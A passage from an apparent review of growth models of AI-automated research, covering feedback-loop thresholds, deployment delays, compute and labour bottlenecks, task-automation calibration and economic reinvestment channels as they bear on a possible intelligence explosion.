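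The one-for-one link between A and research effort is a strong assumption. Forethought partly builds it into its units by counting a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. If A refers to training compute, the link needs separate evidence, because a model that takes less compute to train may not take less to run. If a 1% rise in A brought only 0.5% more research effort, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If better algorithms instead made AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, an r slightly below 1 might be enough.

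Epoch AI adds that research also depends on experiments, and that better software may not greatly reduce the compute those experiments need. In that case, the simple test overestimates the chance of an explosion.

### What a delay changes

In all these equations, better algorithms add to research effort immediately. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time it takes to train, test and deploy a new system. With one letter changed to avoid a clash with r, his equation is

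ẋ(t) = b × f(x(t)) × e^Φ(x(t−τ))

Here x is capability on a logarithmic scale, measured by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. The baseline pace of research is b, and f falls as progress gets harder. Φ is the help researchers get from AI, which depends on capability τ years earlier.

A small gain in x makes further research harder, which slows it at a proportional rate σ. The gain also speeds up later research at the rate χa, where a is the potential boost and χ is the share of it that survives testing, training and deployment. Burtsev calls the ratio χa/σ a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. If it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

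This is the loop gain in other notation. If x is the logarithm of A, then ẋ is the growth rate g_A. Taking logarithms of the Jones law, with research effort responding to A, gives

log g_A = constant − β × log A + λ × ε_RC × ε_CA × log A

The slope from difficulty is β, which corresponds to σ. The slope from feedback is λ × ε_RC × ε_CA, which corresponds to χa. Dividing the feedback slope by the difficulty slope gives r × ε_RC × ε_CA. Burtsev describes his condition and that of Cunningham and colleagues only as "closely related". The two match exactly only if his measure of capability moves in step with log A.

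To see the effect of the delay, imagine that a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path. Let ξ be its lead and v the speed of progress. Then

ξ̇(t) = −vσ × ξ(t) + vχa × ξ(t−τ)

The first term reduces the lead immediately, because the laboratory now faces harder problems. The second increases it after τ years, when the better systems are in use. If the lead is constant, ξ(t) equals ξ(t−τ), and the two terms cancel exactly when χa equals σ. The delay therefore does not change the threshold.

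The delay does affect how fast the lead grows. Each cycle can multiply the lead by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5, doubling the lead takes at least log 2/log 1.5, or about 1.7 cycles. With half-year cycles, that is about 0.85 years. This limit applies only to the lead, and capability itself may be growing much faster for other reasons.

More research helps less as this limit approaches. If vσ is 1 a year, the lead doubles every 1.4 years without the delay and every 2.4 years with it. If research then becomes ten times as fast, the doubling time falls to seven weeks without the delay, but only to about a year with it.

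A fixed half-year delay also prevents the divergence that would otherwise occur after 4.5 years. Researchers can use only systems based on capability from at least half a year earlier, so their output during any half-year is finite. As long as difficulty keeps rising, capability is finite on every date, although it can still grow extremely fast.

But the delay may not stay fixed. Forethought points out that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if algorithms became 30 times as efficient, developers could make training runs a third as long and use the remaining factor of ten to train stronger models. If cycles keep getting shorter, the limit on speed keeps rising.

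### Fast progress below the threshold, slow progress above it

Feedback too weak for self-sustaining acceleration can still make a large difference. In the example with λ and β at 0.4 and outside inputs fixed, A's growth starts at 1.1 log points a year. Over five years, A rises 18-fold without feedback and 41-fold with a loop gain of 0.5. Growth slows in both cases, but much less with feedback.

Progress can also be very fast before it fizzles. Forethought considers a scenario in which AI takes over all research and at first doubles software efficiency in one month, compared with about six months in its estimate for early 2025. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software would still become about 30 times more efficient in a little under a year.

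When outside inputs keep growing, feedback below the threshold raises the long-run growth rate as well. If these inputs grow at the rate n, research effort grows at n + ε_RC × ε_CA × g_A. Since g_A is r times that on a balanced growth path,

g_A = r × n / (1 − loop gain)

A loop gain of 0.5 doubles long-run growth, and a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by five. At a gain of 1 or above, no balanced growth path exists.

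*Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) finds a similar effect in a model of the whole economy, where growth pays for more research equipment. If research comes to depend more on equipment and less on labour, growth rises permanently without becoming explosive. With one set of exponents, the growth rate rises from 1.25 to 1.67 times population growth.

Progress can take years to reach the higher rate, and it accelerates throughout. Suppose outside inputs and A both triple every year, and AI then begins to contribute with a loop gain of 0.5. With λ and β still at 0.4, growth in A rises from 1.1 to 1.98 log points a year over five years, an increase of 80%, and then levels off at 2.2. An observer in the third year would see rapid and accelerating progress, even though the loop gain is only half the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

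By contrast, a system above the threshold can grow slowly. With a loop gain of 1.5, fixed outside inputs and an initial growth rate of 0.1 log points a year, its growth rate after five years is only 0.111. This 11% increase would go unnoticed in noisy data. Fast growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being above the threshold, as Burtsev also concludes.

Crossing the threshold need not be dramatic either. Burtsev simulates a capability scale from 0 to 1, on which difficulty rises without limit near the top. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and uses expert surveys to set the arrival of AGI without feedback at 24 years. The scenarios below differ only in the potential boost a, and the peak ratios follow from his formula:

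| Potential boost (a) | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose most of these parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the dates, which are not predictions. Even when the ratio never exceeds 0.18, feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third row the ratio barely passes 1 and drops below it again well before AGI, yet superintelligence arrives 71 years earlier than without feedback. Most of that gain must come from feedback while the ratio is below 1. In every row the ratio eventually falls towards zero because difficulty keeps rising, though Burtsev notes that a scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and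 start another period of self-amplifying growth.

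## Bottlenecks inside AI research

A loop gain that is above 1 today may not remain above 1, because the elasticities that determine it can change as AI improves. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, but its staff can only prepare 50. If AI doubles the staff's speed, the laboratory can run 100 experiments a week instead of 50. Doubling their speed again adds no experiments, because the chips are already fully used.

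Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could run short in this way. AI may lack research judgement that only people can supply, experiments may need more compute than the laboratory has, or there may be too few chips to run the AI researchers. How much a shortage slows research depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one.

### Substitution between labour and compute

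Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's equation). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%. The usual formula for research effort is then

R = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where E is experimental compute, H is research labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ × H^(1−γ).

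In the table below, γ is 0.5, all quantities start at 1, and research labour grows a hundredfold while experimental compute stays fixed. The last column gives the elasticity of research effort to labour, which starts at 0.5 in every row.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort after the increase | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Elasticity to labour after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
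| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | None | 0.91 |
| 1 (intermediate) | 10 | None | 0.50 |
| 0.83 (weak complements) | 6.0 | 32 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.98 | 2 | 0.01 |

If AI contributes to research through labour, the last column is one factor in the loop gain. A loop gain that starts at 1.5 would fall below the threshold, to 0.85, with weak complements and rise to 2.7 with substitutes.

When AI can do all the work of human researchers, σ also determines how high the returns to research, r, must be for self-sustaining acceleration. With σ above 1, r must exceed 1. With σ at 1, r × (1 − γ) must exceed 1, so r must exceed 3 if the compute weight γ is two-thirds. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) finds that multiplying r by (1 − γ) is enough to bring the effective returns below 1 in one dataset. With σ below 1, research effort hits a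 ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows whatever the value of r.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips each company probably had.

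Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so the data show how far companies moved towards compute in response. If w is the wage and q the price of compute, the relation to estimate is

log(E/L) = σ × log(w/q) + constant

This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their other specification assumes that an experiment is useful only if it is close in size to the largest training runs. What matters then is E/T, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and the relation becomes

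log(E/L) = σ × log(w/q) + (1 − σ) × log T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is compatible with zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, as training runs grew so quickly. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is the relevant input, they spent a larger share on it as it got cheaper, as firms do with substitutes. If the relevant input is instead near-frontier experiments, the share grew as the price rose, which is how firms treat complements.

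Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction matters only if the true fraction changed over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption harms the near-frontier estimate most because it makes E/T constant, so the regression can only detect how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

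The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. A value of 0.89 would make compute and labour weak complements. Something else, such as better research tools, may also have raised both wages and the use of compute, which could bias the estimates. To address this, Whitfill and Wu used only the variation in wages that came from local pay levels. The estimates barely changed, at 2.77 and 0.13, but this check doesn't address the problems with the data on experimental compute.

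Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute, though they admit it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Could laboratories use smaller experiments?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most detailed case against a hard compute bottleneck. It argues that compute matters to research only as a way to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If AI labour doubles too, both inputs in the formula above have doubled, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Laboratories could also design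 experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, or extrapolate from smaller ones.

Forethought responds to the objection that only near-frontier experiments are informative and that these need more compute as the largest models grow. It argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that the number of near-frontier experiments does not strictly limit progress. But total compute for experiments grew throughout the decade, so this is only weak evidence about progress with a fixed stock of chips.

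Some historical evidence also supports the sceptic. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed the literature, ran some small-scale tests, and found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers could not simply have scaled these advances up from small versions, according to the team. Small experiments might therefore be enough for routine improvements but miss the most valuable ones.

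Forethought also doubts that estimates of σ from the rest of the economy apply to AI research. Economists usually see the ratio of labour to capital change by about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. Their data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Forethought finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1. It concludes that a compute bottleneck would make little difference in the early stages of an acceleration.

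That conclusion rests on judgement about the maximum speed of research, not on measurement. The choice of σ within Forethought's range also matters. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 32 if σ is 1, but only by 10 if σ is 0.83.

### Tadepalli's task model

Research could stall on tasks AI cannot do, even with plenty of compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this bottleneck and leaves out experimental compute. He objects that the Jones law treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace any leading researcher. His model instead divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do.

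Tadepalli calls the share of tasks that AI can do "capability". This differs from C, so "automated share", written α, is a clearer name. Efficiency, ν, is what AI produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. Both depend on A, here a general level of AI technology:

1 − α = A^(−μ)
ν = constant × A^η

A 1% rise in A reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% and raises ν, the AI output per unit of compute, by η%. The number of human researchers, L, and the inference compute for research, K, are fixed. The supply of AI labour, measured in human researchers, is X = νK.

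Research tasks are complements, so σ is below 1, but it now measures substitution between tasks. The laboratory assigns people and compute so as to maximise research effort. As long as AI labour is plentiful, people do only the tasks that AI cannot do, and

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This effort can never exceed either of two ceilings. The human ceiling is what the laboratory could achieve with unlimited AI labour. Because σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the first term vanishes as X grows. What remains is

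R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The labour ceiling is R ≤ L + X. When tasks are complements, spreading all labour evenly across them maximises R at L + X.

In the following example, σ is 0.5 and human labour is 1:

| Automated share | AI labour | Human ceiling | Labour ceiling | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 100 | 10,001 | 99 |
| 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 11 | 11 |
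| 99% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 5,050 |

If AI labour grows a thousandfold but the automated share stays the same, effort rises only to 99, because people still have to do a tenth of the work and cannot keep up. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process comes to dominate its cost. If the automated share rises but AI labour does not, effort hardly changes, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. If both increase, effort rises more than 450-fold.

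For self-sustaining acceleration, both ceilings must therefore rise fast enough. As A grows, the labour ceiling eventually rises in proportion to A^η and the human ceiling in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort follows whichever is slower. Under the Jones law, g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β), so the growth rate keeps rising only if

λη > β and λμ/(1 − σ) > β

Dividing both conditions by β gives what Tadepalli calls the efficiency returns and the capability returns:

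r_E = λη/β > 1
r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. In this model, some tasks always remain for humans, but A still goes to infinity in finite time if both returns exceed 1. An explosion therefore does not require full automation if the human share shrinks fast enough.

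### From time horizons to the automated share

The level of technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. On a balanced growth path, however, both returns become ratios of growth rates:

r_E = g_ν / g_R
r_C = g_α / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R that of research effort, and g_α the rate at which the human share shrinks.

Tadepalli sets g_R to the growth in staff at leading laboratories since late 2022, about 0.86 log points a year. He sets g_ν to a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, 1.17 log points a year. The rest goes to three estimates of training efficiency, at 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The average is 0.92, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

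No complete list of AI research tasks is public, so Tadepalli infers g_α from METR's time horizons. He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon h and none that are longer. He also assumes that the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than a given length has a Pareto tail, meaning it is proportional to that length raised to the power −k. The share of work left to humans then shrinks at k times the horizon's growth rate. His main estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

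METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year. Part of this growth came from larger training runs, which the model holds fixed, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% that an earlier study attributes to software. He takes a σ of 0.61 from the GATE model, since nobody has estimated it for research tasks. The capability returns are

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86)

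which is 3.45 with unrounded inputs.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence. The efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of the draws. The capability returns varied more, with 95% between 0.60 and 8.22. Their median was only 2.01, because most of the range for σ lies below 0.61 and much of the range for k lies below 1.31.

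| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only the capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw meets both conditions, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

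### How reliable is the calibration?

Little data supports the Pareto tail. Tadepalli estimates k from 96 of METR's tasks, and only 15 of them take people more than four hours. The estimate also changes with where the tail begins, from 0.52 for tasks above one hour to 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four hours. With a true Pareto tail, k would be about the same at each cutoff.

With the other inputs at their main values, these lower figures reduce the capability returns to 1.9 and 1.4, still above 1. At a k of 0.52, the returns fall below 1 only if σ is below about 0.47. The capability condition therefore holds even at a much lower k, unless tasks are also strongly complementary.

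A bigger problem is that the longest measured task takes 18.5 hours, so the data include almost none of the longer tasks that matter for future systems. METR also chose these tasks to test AI systems, not to represent a laboratory's work. If researchers spend many of their hours on projects lasting weeks or months, the true distribution has a fatter tail than the sample, and each doubling of the horizon automates less work.

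A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. A good researcher may take five minutes to decide which of ten experiments to run, yet an AI system that completes 12-hour coding tasks may do it badly. If we assume that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, we count such decisions as automated. The horizon is also only the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, but this matters less because the calculation uses the horizon's growth rate, not its level.

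Tadepalli models improvement at a task AI can already do as higher efficiency, so one excellent attempt is worth a fixed number of adequate ones. He acknowledges that he criticises the same assumption in the Jones law, but finds it more acceptable within a task than for research as a whole. The assumption may be roughly right for writing routine code, but it seems much less plausible for choosing a research direction, because many mediocre guesses do not add up to a very good one.

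This treatment probably understates the efficiency returns. The falling cost of reaching a fixed test score doesn't capture work too good for any number of older systems to have produced. As Tadepalli notes, the model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any human.

Omitting experimental compute has the opposite effect. If near-frontier experiments and labour are strong complements, experimental compute also limits research effort, and progress could stall even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. Counting experimental compute as a research input would also raise g_R to about 1.15, which alone would lower the efficiency returns to 0.80. Because the simulation leaves out this bottleneck, it could not measure the effect of uncertainty about it, and the result that efficiency matters most holds only among the six inputs in the model.

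The efficiency returns are also sensitive to how Tadepalli combines his sources. Of the four estimates, only the one for inference measures the quantity in his model. Used alone, it would give returns of 1.36, but it comes from a small set of publicly available models over about a year and a half. Plausible choices give returns both above and below 1, so the calibration does not settle whether the efficiency condition holds.

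### Temporary spurts

A task model treats all improvements to AI as additions to one level of technology. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens if AI can improve only some of the algorithms that a system depends on. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process initially uses half the compute, and AI improves only the second. A tenfold gain in A₂ then multiplies A by 1.82, and a hundredfold gain multiplies it by 1.98. No gain in A₂, however large, can more than double A.

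The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ is A₁/(A₁ + A₂), which falls from 0.5 to 0.09 after the tenfold gain. This elasticity is one link in the feedback loop, so the loop weakens as AI improves the process it is good at. Progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast, however many AI researchers work on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures, where ideas are harder to check. Rapid early gains from AI research are therefore weak evidence of lasting acceleration if they come mainly from easily checked work.

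### Narrow and broad capability

Even if algorithmic efficiency keeps accelerating, AI may not become more useful in general at the same pace. Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow part, C₁, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad part, C₂, which raises economic output. Only C₁ belongs to the feedback loop. A laboratory's AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI more efficient while improving slowly at running a business or treating patients.

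The growth rate of broad capability is the growth rate of A multiplied by the elasticity of C₂ to A. Broad capability therefore accelerates only if that elasticity falls more slowly than the growth rate of A rises. Suppose the growth rate of A rises by 58% with each tenfold gain in A, as in the earlier example with a loop gain of 1.5. If the elasticity halves over one tenfold gain, broad capability grows about 21% more slowly at the end of it than at the start.

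The elasticity could fall because broad skills need data that better algorithms cannot supply. In programming, games and mathematics, AI systems can check their own work and learn from the result, whereas most jobs give slower and less clear feedback. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But a narrow system that optimises benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help with broader tasks.

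## Compute, data and revenue as feedback channels

Broad AI capability may do little for algorithmic research directly, but it earns revenue that a laboratory can spend on chips. An analysis that holds training compute and other outside inputs fixed omits this channel. When those inputs respond to AI progress, a better system can lead to the next one without making researchers more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues trace a path from capability to economic output, Y, and from Y to compute for training, experiments and research inference. Y can stand for a whole economy's output or for one AI company's revenue. More training compute raises capability directly. More compute for experiments and research inference raises research effort, which improves algorithms and then capability. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within companies.

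Wider use of AI also produces data, though how much this helps is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering the text used in early training seems to give a one-time gain. But AI could help build the environments in which models later learn by trial and error, so the supply of that kind of data might grow with capability. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an opposing argument, that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which makes a data shortage less likely to hold models back.

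Chip design has had its own feedback loop for decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips power better chip design tools. AI that helped design chips would connect this loop to AI research.

### Several research sectors

A single loop gain cannot describe sectors that help one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a general growth model in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. The elasticities form a feedback matrix, with a row for each sector that receives help and a column for each that gives it. Here is an invented example:

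| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of software improvements | +0.6% | +0.4% |
| Flow of chip improvements | +0.5% | +0.6% |

If only software improves, its progress slows. A 1% gain in software raises the flow of new improvements by only 0.6%, so the growth rate falls by about 0.4%. The same is true if only chips improve.

If software improves by 1% and chips by 1.118%, the flow of software improvements rises by 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.118, or 1.047%, and the flow of chip improvements rises by 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.118, or 1.171%. Each flow's percentage increase is 1.047 times that of its stock, so both growth rates go up.

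The common factor, 1.047, is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which replaces the single total elasticity of Ȧ to A. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if this eigenvalue exceeds 1. When both sectors have the same elasticity to themselves, the formula is short:

0.6 + √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.05

The acceleration depends on links in both directions. If better chips did nothing for software research, the eigenvalue would be 0.6, however much software helped chip designers. If better chips raised the flow of software improvements by 0.3% instead of 0.4%, the eigenvalue would be 0.99, just too low for growth to accelerate. Even at 1.05 the acceleration is slow, because the growth rate of software eventually rises by only about 5% for each log point that software gains.

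Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating software research fully and other sectors by only 5% produces a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years.

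This result assumes full automation of software research, which goes well beyond what OpenAI reports of its own work. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. Tadepalli's model similarly requires the share of work left to humans to shrink quickly. Neither result is much help if the remaining tasks turn out to be hard to automate.

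### Adding the economic loops

For one research sector whose progress also earns money, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition with three channels. In the notation used so far, acceleration requires

r × ε_RC × ε_CA + ε_YC × (ε_CT + ε_CD) + r × ε_CA × ε_YC × (ε_RE + ε_RK) > 1

where D is data and each ε is the elasticity of the first subscript to the second. The right-hand column of the table below uses invented values. In it, r and ε_RC are 1, ε_YC is 0.6, ε_CA and ε_CT are 0.5, ε_CD is 0.1, and the two elasticities of research effort to compute add up to 0.6.

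| Channel | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI adds to research effort | r × ε_RC × ε_CA | 0.50 |
| Revenue buys training compute and data | ε_YC × (ε_CT + ε_CD) | 0.36 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | r × ε_CA × ε_YC × (ε_RE + ε_RK) | 0.18 |

The sum is 1.04, so progress accelerates even though the original loop gain is only half of what acceleration would require from that loop alone. The formula assumes that purchases of compute and data rise one for one with output. It also assumes that neither the research loop from A to itself nor the loop through training compute and data is self-sustaining on its own.

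The feedback loop through training compute and data involves no research. A company could accelerate with its existing algorithms if doubling its training compute and data more than doubled its revenue.

Anyone who wants to use the condition needs five elasticities that the simpler model did not require:

- output to capability
- capability to training compute
- capability to data
- algorithmic improvements to experimental compute
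- algorithmic improvements to inference compute

Only the elasticity of capability to training compute has good estimates, from comparisons of models trained with different amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues use the same estimate for ε_CA, the elasticity of capability to algorithms, because they assume that algorithms and training compute affect capability only through their product.

That assumption may fail. They cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, and illustrate an extreme version with

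C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further adds nothing. AI could then discover better algorithms without increasing capability until more chips were available. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a milder explanation, that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were scaling up their runs. With fixed compute, they might have looked for different ones.

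### Feedback between laboratories

Laboratories also help one another by publishing, losing staff to rivals and selling access to their models. Burtsev extends his reproduction number to this case with a matrix. Each entry is the gain that one laboratory's advance brings to another (or to itself), divided by the rate at which the receiving laboratory's research gets harder.

Suppose the numbers from the earlier example describe two laboratories. After one development cycle, an advance worth 1 at the first laboratory produces a gain of 0.6 there and 0.5 at its rival. Over the next three cycles, the combined gain grows from 1.1 to 1.16, 1.22 and 1.27. If the laboratories were isolated, the original advance would fade to 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13. Each laboratory could therefore correctly measure its own feedback as below the threshold even though feedback across the industry was above it.

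Burtsev simulates three such networks, starting from the scenario with a potential boost of 3. Without a network, that scenario reached AGI after 12.9 years and superintelligence after 24.7.

| Network | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, little exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open exchange between weaker laboratories | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
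| Rival national blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The open network reaches superintelligence first even though it has the least research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories, so its advantage must come from the matrix. But Burtsev chose how strongly improvements spread in each network. The simulation therefore shows what strong exchange would do, but doesn't test whether openness would produce it. Nobody has measured these transfers between real laboratories.

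### What the growth figures suggest

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast the relevant quantities have grown:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue of AI laboratories | About 3-fold, with outliers such as Anthropic |
| Total stock of AI chips | About 3.3-fold |
| Training compute of notable models | 4- to 5-fold since 2010, with little data after 2024 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2- to 3-fold, 2023–2025 |

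These figures allow a very rough estimate of the economic channels. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective training compute grows by 2.60 log points a year. Revenue grows by 1.10 log points. If better AI caused all of the revenue growth, 1% more effective compute would bring 0.42% more revenue. The channel through training compute would then contribute 0.42, ignoring data.

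If r is 1 and compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, the research channel adds 0.28. The economic channels would then total 0.70, and the original loop gain would need to be only 0.30. The two-thirds share is in line with an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing models.

This is probably too high, because revenue also grows when more people hear about a product or when a company charges more for what it already offers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit to chatbot users substantially exceeds the companies' revenue, so companies have plenty of room to raise prices. The growth rates also come from different periods.

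Chip supply is another reason for caution. One company can use 1% more revenue to buy 1% more compute without raising the price much. If all companies try this at once when chip factories are already busy, they mostly bid up the price. If 1% more revenue buys only 0.5% more compute, the strength of the economic channels falls from 0.70 to 0.35. These channels could still matter a lot, but the figures don't show whether they are enough to push the industry past the threshold.

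Even the rough size of AI's effect on the whole economy is in dispute. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with claims that world output could grow by more than 30% a year. If AI investment stayed a constant share of output, Acemoglu's forecast would leave that investment almost unchanged after a decade, while 30% annual growth would multiply it by nearly 14. Potlogea and Ho lean towards moderate optimism because, in the GATE model, AI drives faster growth more easily than they expected and justifies much larger investment.

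### Present or expected capability?

The argument so far assumes that companies sell a good system and spend the proceeds, but Cunningham and colleagues report that laboratories' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations. They therefore suggest that Y could also stand for the whole budget. ε_YC would then measure how much extra money, from sales or fundraising, an improvement in capability brings in.

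Investment based on expected capability can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose investors pay for a data centre in 2026 because they expect it to train a very profitable model in 2028. Spending rises two years before the model exists, so someone looking at the dates might see only an effect of investment on capability, and miss that investors' expectations of capability caused the spending. The same reversal is an obstacle for statistical tests that rely on timing.

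Whether there is a loop depends on where investors' belief came from. If they extrapolate from test results and sales, current capability affects funding, perhaps faster than revenue could, because an impressive model can attract investment before it earns any revenue. If they are responding to low interest rates or general enthusiasm, outside conditions drive funding, and funding affects capability but not the reverse. Both cases produce the same boom, but they can be distinguished when a new model disappoints, since funding that follows capability should then fall even if interest rates and general enthusiasm stay the same.

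Expectations can also confirm themselves. Investors who expect rapid progress buy the chips that help bring it about, and they may cause a slowdown by holding back money when they expect one. Both outcomes are then consistent with the same technology, as in the models with loops that have more than one solution. To measure the strength of this channel, Cunningham and colleagues would like to know how laboratories' cost of raising money changes when their systems improve.

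### How fast each loop runs

The software loop is the quickest. A company can use a new model in its own research within months, and Burtsev assumes a half-year lag between an improvement and its effect on research. Better chip designs take longer to affect research because manufacturers must first make the chips and data centres must install them. Adding data centres and power supplies depends on the pace of construction.

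The economy-wide loop is slower still, since other firms have to adopt AI and produce more with it before they can finance more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration partly because they expect the larger loops to be slow.

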